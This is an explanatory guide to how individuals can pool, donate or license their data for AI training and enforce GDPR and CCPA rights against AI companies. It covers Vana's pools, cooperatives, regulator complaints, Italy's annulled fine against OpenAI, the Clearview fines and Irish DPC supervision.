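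The pool's main product was a model that writes Reddit posts. Winn reports in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that the members owned the model, decided how others could use it and were to receive a share of the income each time someone used it. In a 2024 interview, Kazlauskas described it as "mostly focused on shitposting" (deliberately silly posts). Neither source mentions a sale to an outside AI company or a payment from Reddit, so they are evidence that people would join a pool, but not that anyone would bargain with its members.

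Vana has since added pools for other kinds of data, such as sleep records and posts on X. Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025) reports, using Vana's figures, that by September 2025 more than a million people had contributed to at least one pool and a typical contributor had earned a few dollars. Vana had already claimed 1.1 million users when it launched the Reddit pool, so it is hard to tell from these totals how much it has grown.

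### Donations for research and open models

People also give data away, often for research. In a project by Savvas Zannettou and colleagues (2024), 347 people exported and donated their TikTok histories. These contained records of 9.2 million recommended videos, which researchers could not easily have obtained from TikTok. The study was about how people watch TikTok, so it didn't need millions of participants to be useful.

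Donations have also helped to train language models. In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated some 161,000 messages for OpenAssistant, a project organised by the association LAION. This closely matches conscious data contribution as Vincent and Hecht describe it, except that the volunteers wrote new text instead of moving old chats. The project used the messages to adapt existing open models into chatbots. Adapting a model takes far less text than training the original, so a few thousand people can make a difference. But they still depend on a company or institute that has paid to train the original model.

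In another project, WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected a million of them. The dataset is a useful alternative to the chat logs that large companies keep private, but it also shows the risk of sharing chats, because people reveal more than they intend to. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined such conversations and found information that could identify someone in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from a landlord usually pastes in the names and address too.

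### Cooperatives and the Data Governance Act

Members of a data pool have to trust whoever runs it. In a *data cooperative*, the members own the organisation that runs the pool. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets its members store health data and decide which research projects may use it. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, helps ride-hailing drivers request their data from the platforms and aims to pool it for negotiations over pay and working conditions. The data is useful to drivers mainly as evidence of how a company sets fares and allocates work, not because the company needs it for training.

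*From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) proposes that cooperatives also coordinate protests by telling members when to withdraw their attention from a company. Its prototype lets people re-rank search results using labels that their cooperative supplies. The design deals with what people see online, so it would need a lot of adapting before a cooperative could use it to negotiate over training data.

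The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets rules for organisations that connect people who have data with companies that want to use it. Such an intermediary must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. The Act also covers cooperatives that act as intermediaries and whose main aims include helping members use their rights and negotiating terms on their behalf. A non-profit that collects donated data for the public good can register as a "data altruism organisation".

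A cooperative of forum users could negotiate with an AI developer for Katrin in Freiburg. It could not take over her GDPR rights, because these are personal and she cannot give them up. She could still withdraw her consent after the cooperative signed a licence, and the developer would have to allow for that in the price. Few organisations have registered under the Data Governance Act. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move that Act's rules into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for intermediaries, so members might find it harder to tell which pools follow the rules.

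### Whether the bargain is worth making

Reddit's users can pool their exports, but pooling doesn't remove copies of the same posts that scrapers may already have. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped millions of users' comments after being asked to stop and had trained on personal data without users' consent. Anthropic disputed the claims, according to Fortune (2025).

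Supporters of pools reply that new private data are worth more than old public data. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a start-up that makes this argument, but the start-up earns money from the sales. Stronger evidence in the same article is that Meta had just released a coding agent that costs much less if customers let the company train on their work. A company that offers a discount for data evidently still needs it, so users who refuse together would be withholding something it needs.

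The main obstacle is that few people take part. Reddit had about 73 million daily visitors at the end of 2023, and the pool's 140,000 members equalled about 0.2% of that number. In the simulations, a small competitor needed 10% to 20% of users to come close to a large one. More people also say they want to protest than actually do. In a survey cited in the data leverage framework, half of respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's products in protest, while 30% were already doing so. Another study found that only a minority of people who deleted the dating app Grindr had tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

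A smaller group can still have leverage if its members' contributions are hard to replace. If a programming forum's few hundred most active experts on one language acted together, an AI developer might find it cheaper to negotiate with them than to replace their contributions. A group can also gather evidence that its data was used in training, because membership inference tests work much better on a collection of documents than on one post.

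Even a successful group might not earn much. Tunguz reports that Reddit expected more than $66 million from licensing its content to AI developers in 2024. If Reddit had shared all of that among its daily visitors, each would have received about 90 cents. Users can fairly complain that they get nothing from these deals, but Vana's typical payouts are so small because there is little money per person. A group would probably gain more by demanding better terms, such as a promise to honour deletion requests in every copy of the dataset.

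Reddit's terms let users license their own posts to others. But a developer that can buy the whole archive from Reddit has little reason to pay a pool of users for a small part of it. The pool has to offer something Reddit doesn't sell, such as the private messages included in the Reddit pool.

Newer companies expect the market to grow. Wheatley (2026), in *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid*, reports that SignSplit will pay people according to how often developers use their data. Its $400 million in funding reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show how much contributors will earn. Mozilla Data Collective (2026) has opened a marketplace where organisations can charge for datasets. People whose speech or writing is in those datasets will be paid only if the organisations share the money with them.

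Private messages also make pools a privacy risk. Winn reports that members contributed messages to the Reddit pool, which raises the same problem as Katrin's messages in Jonas's Facebook archive. Vana says it encrypts members' data with keys they control and lets developers run computations on the pool without seeing individual records. If this works as described, it protects the stored files, but a model could still memorise a message it trains on, and members can't remove the message from the model by withdrawing their keys.

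Pools can reduce the risk by accepting only public posts, removing other people's messages before upload and testing a finished model for memorised text. Anyone joining should also check who is legally responsible for the data. In Freiburg, Katrin would have GDPR rights against whoever runs the pool. If she lived in Fresno, the CCPA might not apply to a small start-up running the pool, so she could have moved her chats from a large company that must delete them on request to one that need not.

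## Complaints, regulators and courts

A company that ignores Katrin's letter breaks the law, but usually nothing happens to it unless she takes the matter further. In Freiburg she can complain to a regulator, sue the company or have an organisation act for her. In Fresno she can report the company but can't sue it for ignoring a deletion request. In both places she should keep her request, proof of the date she sent it and any reply. She should send one reminder after the deadline, since the EDPB's report on erasure found that untrained staff sometimes miss requests.

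### Complaining to a data protection authority

A complaint under the GDPR is free and needs no lawyer. Article 77 lets Katrin complain in the country where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. She can therefore write in German to the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, even if the company is in Dublin:

> I am complaining under Article 77 of the GDPR about the company named below. On 2 October I asked it to erase my chats, including any copies set aside for training. It has not replied. I attach my request, my reminder and proof that the company received both. Please order it to comply under Article 58(2)(c), and tell me within three months what progress you have made. If you pass my complaint to another authority, please tell me which one.

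If the company operates across the EU from a main office in another member state, the regulator in that state becomes the *lead authority*. The GDPR calls this arrangement the one-stop-shop, because the company deals with one regulator instead of thirty. The complaint then goes through these steps:

1. The Baden-Württemberg authority checks the complaint and passes it to the lead authority, which for many large technology companies is the Irish DPC.
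2. The lead authority may try to settle the matter between Katrin and the company. If that fails, it investigates.
3. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
4. If the authorities can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision. If the authorities reject the complaint, the Baden-Württemberg authority issues the rejection instead, so that Katrin can challenge it in a German court.

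A company with no office in the EU has no lead authority, and each national regulator can act against it.

An authority can order a company to answer a request, erase data or stop training, and it can fine the company, but it can't award Katrin any money. If the authority doesn't deal with her complaint, or tells her nothing for three months, Article 78 lets her take it to court. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), noyb sued German authorities that had not acted on some of its complaints for years.

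### How long a complaint takes

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself. It produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's regulator, arguing that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

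Norway passed the case to Ireland, and the last entry in noyb's public timeline is an update from the DPC on 30 June 2025. The complaint was still pending after a year and eight months.

An earlier noyb complaint shows some of the causes of delay. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said that it could block the answer to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. noyb's case timeline, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records a failed attempt at a settlement, a dispute over a confidential letter, and the Austrian regulator's conclusion in September that it was not solely responsible for the case. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025, almost nine months after noyb had filed it, and was still pending late that year.

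The last column below gives rough estimates based on cases like these, except for the Cologne court's 11 days. No regulator publishes typical durations for AI complaints.

| Route | Time limit in law | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a company in the same country | News of progress within three months; Austria's authority must decide within six | Several months to more than a year |
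| Complaint about a company in another EU country | News of progress within three months | Two years or more |
| Urgent court order in Germany | None | Days or weeks; the Cologne court ruled on Meta's plan 11 days after the application |
| Claim for compensation in Germany | None | About a year, and longer after an appeal |
| Complaint to a Californian regulator | None | A year or more if it leads to a penalty, which most complaints won't |

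### Suing the company

Katrin can sue the company without waiting for a regulator. Under Article 79, she can do so in Germany, where she lives, or in a country where the company has an office, and ask the judge to order the erasure. noyb says a lawsuit avoids the cross-border procedure between regulators but usually costs more than a complaint. In Germany the losing side normally pays both sides' costs, so a weak claim can be expensive.

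A person can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR if they prove a breach, damage and a link between the two. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, which had guessed people's political leanings, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach alone isn't enough, but that the damage need not be serious. In later cases the Court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and so can feelings such as annoyance, if the person proves them.

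The most useful German precedent is a November 2024 Federal Court of Justice decision on scraped Facebook data. Strangers had used Facebook's contact search to match phone numbers with the profiles of about 533 million people, and published the results in 2021. The court decided that losing control of one's data is itself damage, even if nobody has misused the data, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation for the loss of control alone.

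If a chatbot tells Katrin's colleagues about her migraines, she can point to a specific harm and may win more. If a developer merely keeps her forum post in its dataset, €100 is a more realistic guess, and she would have to show that the developer's copy caused the harm, rather than the forum's own page. Few people would sue for that amount, so group actions matter.

### Letting an organisation act

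Article 80 lets a non-profit organisation complain or sue on a person's behalf, as noyb did for Holmen. Under a separate EU directive on representative actions, a member state can approve organisations to sue for a group of consumers and ask a court to stop a practice or order compensation for everyone affected. Austria and Ireland have approved noyb, which can therefore bring such cases in any member state.

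noyb began preparing its first collective claim in 2025, against the Austrian credit agency CRIF. More than 2,400 people let it have copies of their credit data so that it could test whether the scores were reliable. It has also considered a claim over Meta's AI training. By its calculation, €500 for each of about 400 million European users would come to €200 billion. At the German court's €100, the total would still be €40 billion. No court has awarded anything close to either sum, and the Cologne court thought Meta's training was probably lawful. The figures mainly explain why a company might take a threatened group claim more seriously than a letter from Katrin.

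### Reporting a company in California

In Fresno, Katrin can complain to CalPrivacy or the state's Attorney General, which both enforce the CCPA. CalPrivacy accepts complaints through its website, including anonymous ones. If she swears that her complaint is true, the agency must tell her in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why, so a sworn complaint is usually better. Neither office acts as her lawyer. A business can face a civil penalty of up to $2,663 for each violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional or involved someone it knew to be under 16, but none of that money goes to her.

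Katrin can't sue over an ignored deletion request because the CCPA allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches, in which poor security exposes details such as social security numbers or passwords. After such a breach, she could claim between $107 and $799 without proving a loss. The CCPA also bars people from using its other provisions as the basis for a private lawsuit under another law, so she can't sue over the ignored request as an unfair business practice. She could still sue over something that is unlawful for another reason, such as a broken contract.

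This was a political compromise. The ballot measure that led to the CCPA would have let people sue more widely, but its sponsor withdrew it in 2018 when legislators passed the Act instead. In 2019 Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General, backed a bill to allow lawsuits over any violation, arguing that his office couldn't enforce the whole law alone. Businesses feared a flood of class actions over technical mistakes, and the bill died in committee. Fixed damages multiplied by millions of customers can ruin a company over a faulty web form, but without them a company risks almost nothing by ignoring a single request.

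### What California has penalised

Outside the data broker cases, California's regulators have mostly penalised companies for making it hard to opt out of the sale or sharing of data.

| Year | Company | Regulator | Main complaint | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sephora, a cosmetics chain | Attorney General | It sold data without saying so and ignored opt-out signals from browsers | $1.2 million |
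| 2025 | Honda | CalPrivacy | It demanded too much information from people opting out | $632,500 |
| 2025 | Healthline, a health website | Attorney General | Its opt-out didn't work, and it shared article titles that suggested readers' illnesses | $1.55 million |
| 2025 | Tractor Supply, a retailer | CalPrivacy | It didn't properly honour opt-outs | $1.35 million |
| 2026 | PlayOn Sports, a school sports company | CalPrivacy | It gave people no adequate way to opt out | $1.1 million |
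| 2026 | Lyft | Attorney General | Its app had no way to opt out of sales | $1.8 million |

In a CalPrivacy decision, Ford agreed to pay a fine for adding unnecessary steps to its opt-out process. A single complaint can matter, since the Tractor Supply investigation began with one from a customer in Placerville. The Lyft settlement, announced in October, requires the company to put an opt-out in its app, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

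None of these cases concerned training an AI model, and none was mainly about a refusal to delete. An investigator can easily prove that an opt-out is broken by pressing the button and watching what the website does, but only someone inside the company can see whether it erased Katrin's chats from a training dataset.

The Healthline case is the most relevant to AI training. California's Attorney General argued that sharing revealing data with advertisers breached the CCPA's rule that a business may use information only for purposes people would reasonably expect. A regulator could make the same argument against a chatbot company that trains on conversations about migraines, but none has. The Federal Trade Commission, not California, issued the American orders to delete whole models.

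### Italy's fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to refuse the use of their data for training, and the Garante lifted the ban.

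The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company:

- had not reported the bug to the Garante as a data breach;
- had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- had not told people enough about how it used their data;
- had no system to check users' ages;
- had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

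The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The judge ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. But on 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks before that date and decided nine months after it.

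The Garante argued that it had kept only the breaches that had ended by February 2024 and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. According to the opinion, the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the judge read to mean that it can also arise with finished ones. Otherwise a court would have to examine the breaches before it could decide which regulator was allowed to examine them. Other European regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

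In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object that the judge explained how Italy lost its power but not how Ireland gained power over conduct that ended before the Irish subsidiary counted as an establishment. They fear that nobody can now punish what OpenAI did at the launch. In its commentary *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm is less worried and presumes that the DPC will take up the alleged breaches.

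The scholars' worry seems justified for a one-off failure such as the unreported bug. The worry is weaker for training, because OpenAI has kept training models since 2024 and Ireland can certainly examine those. The judge's concern for certainty is also reasonable, since a regulator could otherwise keep almost any case by calling the breach finished. But a company could exploit the ruling by opening an office in a country of its choice once investigations elsewhere become threatening. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the Garante could still appeal when the reasoning appeared, and Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

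The annulment doesn't mean that OpenAI's training was lawful, so Katrin can still argue in her own case that it wasn't, but she can't rely on the Italian decision to prove it. Italy also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, but left the training of its model to a separate inquiry.

### Clearview AI and fines nobody has collected

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the web and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces. It claims to have more than 60 billion images. If a scraper found Katrin's open photo page, it could have put her in such a database.

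European regulators agreed about Clearview far more readily than about chatbots. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million when the company didn't comply. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Several of them ordered it to stop collecting their residents' faces and delete what it had. Clearview didn't challenge these decisions, and noyb reports that it ignores them. Regulators have found no way to enforce the fines or the bans, because the company has no office in the EU. No public evidence shows that it has carried out the general deletion orders.

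In 2021, after a resident complained, Hamburg's regulator told Clearview to delete the numerical profile of the resident's face, but the order didn't cover the photographs.

In 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. Prosecutors can pursue managers personally and use EU-wide criminal procedures, so executives could be arrested if they travel to Europe. The United Kingdom is the only place in Europe where Clearview has contested a fine in court, and that case isn't over.

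People in Illinois have a claim on Clearview that no European has. The state's law on biometric data lets individuals sue, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the people affected a stake, valued at about $50 million, in the company. They will get money only if Clearview is sold, goes public or otherwise pays out.

### Supervision instead of fines in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to deal with most AI products before they launch. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the DPC their plans and it recommends changes. The DPC did this for about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. A separate DPC statement (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and DeepSeek among the companies involved. In *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares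 to issue a report*, Linkomies reports that Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May that AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies and that generative AI made up 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total.

Most of the engagements ended in recommendations. Transparency problems came up in 72% of the decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies thought they had good reasons for saying little. For example, a bank that describes its fraud detection in detail may help fraudsters avoid it. But the DPC holds that telling people afterwards never makes up for failing to tell them before processing begins. It also criticises notices that are hard to find or attached to a feature people don't use. Katrin can cite both points if she learned about training only after it had happened.

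The best argument for supervision is that it can keep data out of a model, whereas a fine comes after the model has been trained on them. The DPC's dealings with Meta, X and the companies behind AI agents each delayed or stopped training on some data, though X conceded only after the DPC went to the High Court. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits such pressure, and Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT, with real changes to products that hundreds of millions of people use.

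Supervision also has drawbacks for someone like Katrin. She isn't a party to these talks, usually can't see what the DPC recommended and can't appeal against it. A recommendation sets no precedent that she could use against another company. The DPC's report is the regulator's account of its own work, and its figure of 180 counts the products it discussed, whether or not the talks improved them. Most of the concessions that outsiders can check came when the DPC could credibly threaten to stop the processing.

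### Why enforcement is weak

Only 1.3% of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. That figure overstates how weak enforcement is, because many complaints are minor and regulators can resolve them without a fine. Still, no European fine over the launch of ChatGPT now stands, and Clearview has ignored about €100 million in fines.

Regulators lack staff and money. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, worth €47,000 in total, according to *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (PPC Land, 2026). Ireland's regulator is much better funded and has 295 employees, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026). But it received 16,160 new cases that year, up 45%, and concluded 11,734, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026). *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*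 (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that regulators across Europe attribute much of the rise to complaints that people write with language models. Katrin can use a language model to check her letter, but she should keep it to a page and attach the evidence.

Staffing explains delays better than it explains the outcome for OpenAI, since the Garante had the resources to finish its investigation. The cross-border procedure better explains that outcome. It also slowed both of noyb's ChatGPT complaints, which spent months with one regulator before going to another. The DPC concluded only 208 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, though that was 43% more than the year before, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. Disagreement between regulators also takes time. Eleven authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the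 EDPB made Ireland raise the fine, which ended up at €225 million.

Rulings are harder to enforce against companies with no office in the EU. This is the main problem with Clearview, where the regulators agreed, the law was fairly clear and the fines were large. It matters less when a company needs European customers. Italy could enforce its ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which had no EU office, because the service depends on Italian users being able to reach it. Clearview needs only photographs from Europe, and it can copy those from anywhere.

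Much of the law is unsettled. The EDPB gave no common view on AI training until December 2024, and its guidelines on scraping are still a draft. A regulator that fines a company before the rules are clear may lose in court. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over advertising. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator hadn't properly considered whether the company was at fault. PPC Land reports that annulled or contested fines make up nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. But regulators can't make the law clearer without deciding cases, so holding back also prolongs the uncertainty.

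noyb adds that some regulators, especially the DPC, don't want to enforce the law against large American companies. It points out that one of Ireland's three commissioners, appointed in 2025, spent nearly eight years at Meta, and that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies. The low collection rate mostly reflects appeals, and the DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, more than any other authority, which is hard to square with a simple refusal to act. noyb has stronger evidence in its own complaint about Meta from 25 May 2018, the first day of the GDPR. In January 2025, after the DPC had resisted an EDPB instruction to investigate part of it further, the EU's General Court ruled that the instruction was lawful.

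### New procedural rules from April 2027

The EU has tried to fix the cross-border delays with a regulation on GDPR procedure, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in November 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, but according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, it covers only cross-border complaints and investigations that begin after 2 April 2027. Complaints within one country stay under national rules.

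The main change is a deadline for the lead authority, which will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision and can take up to 12 more in the most complex cases. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. All countries will also use the same test for whether a complaint is complete enough to proceed. At present, an authority may accept a complaint that the lead authority then finds inadequate under its own country's rules.

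Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* (2026) explains that authorities will be able to close a complaint early if the alleged breach has stopped. A company could ignore Katrin's deletion request for a year, erase the chats once a regulator writes to it, and perhaps avoid a decision. She will be able to object, and it would be worth doing so if the company has deleted the chats from her account but hasn't said what happened to the training copies.

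The regulation wouldn't have prevented the Rome ruling, which was about who had the power to decide, not how long the decision took. It also doesn't help collect fines from companies outside the EU. Even the longest deadline, 27 months, covers only the draft decision, not any later dispute between regulators or appeal to a court.

Holmen's case will remain under the old rules, and so will any complaint Katrin files this winter. If a company is about to train on her data, she would do better to complain now than to wait until April for the deadlines. If the company is still refusing in April, she can make a new request, and a new complaint about the refusal of that request should fall under the new rules.
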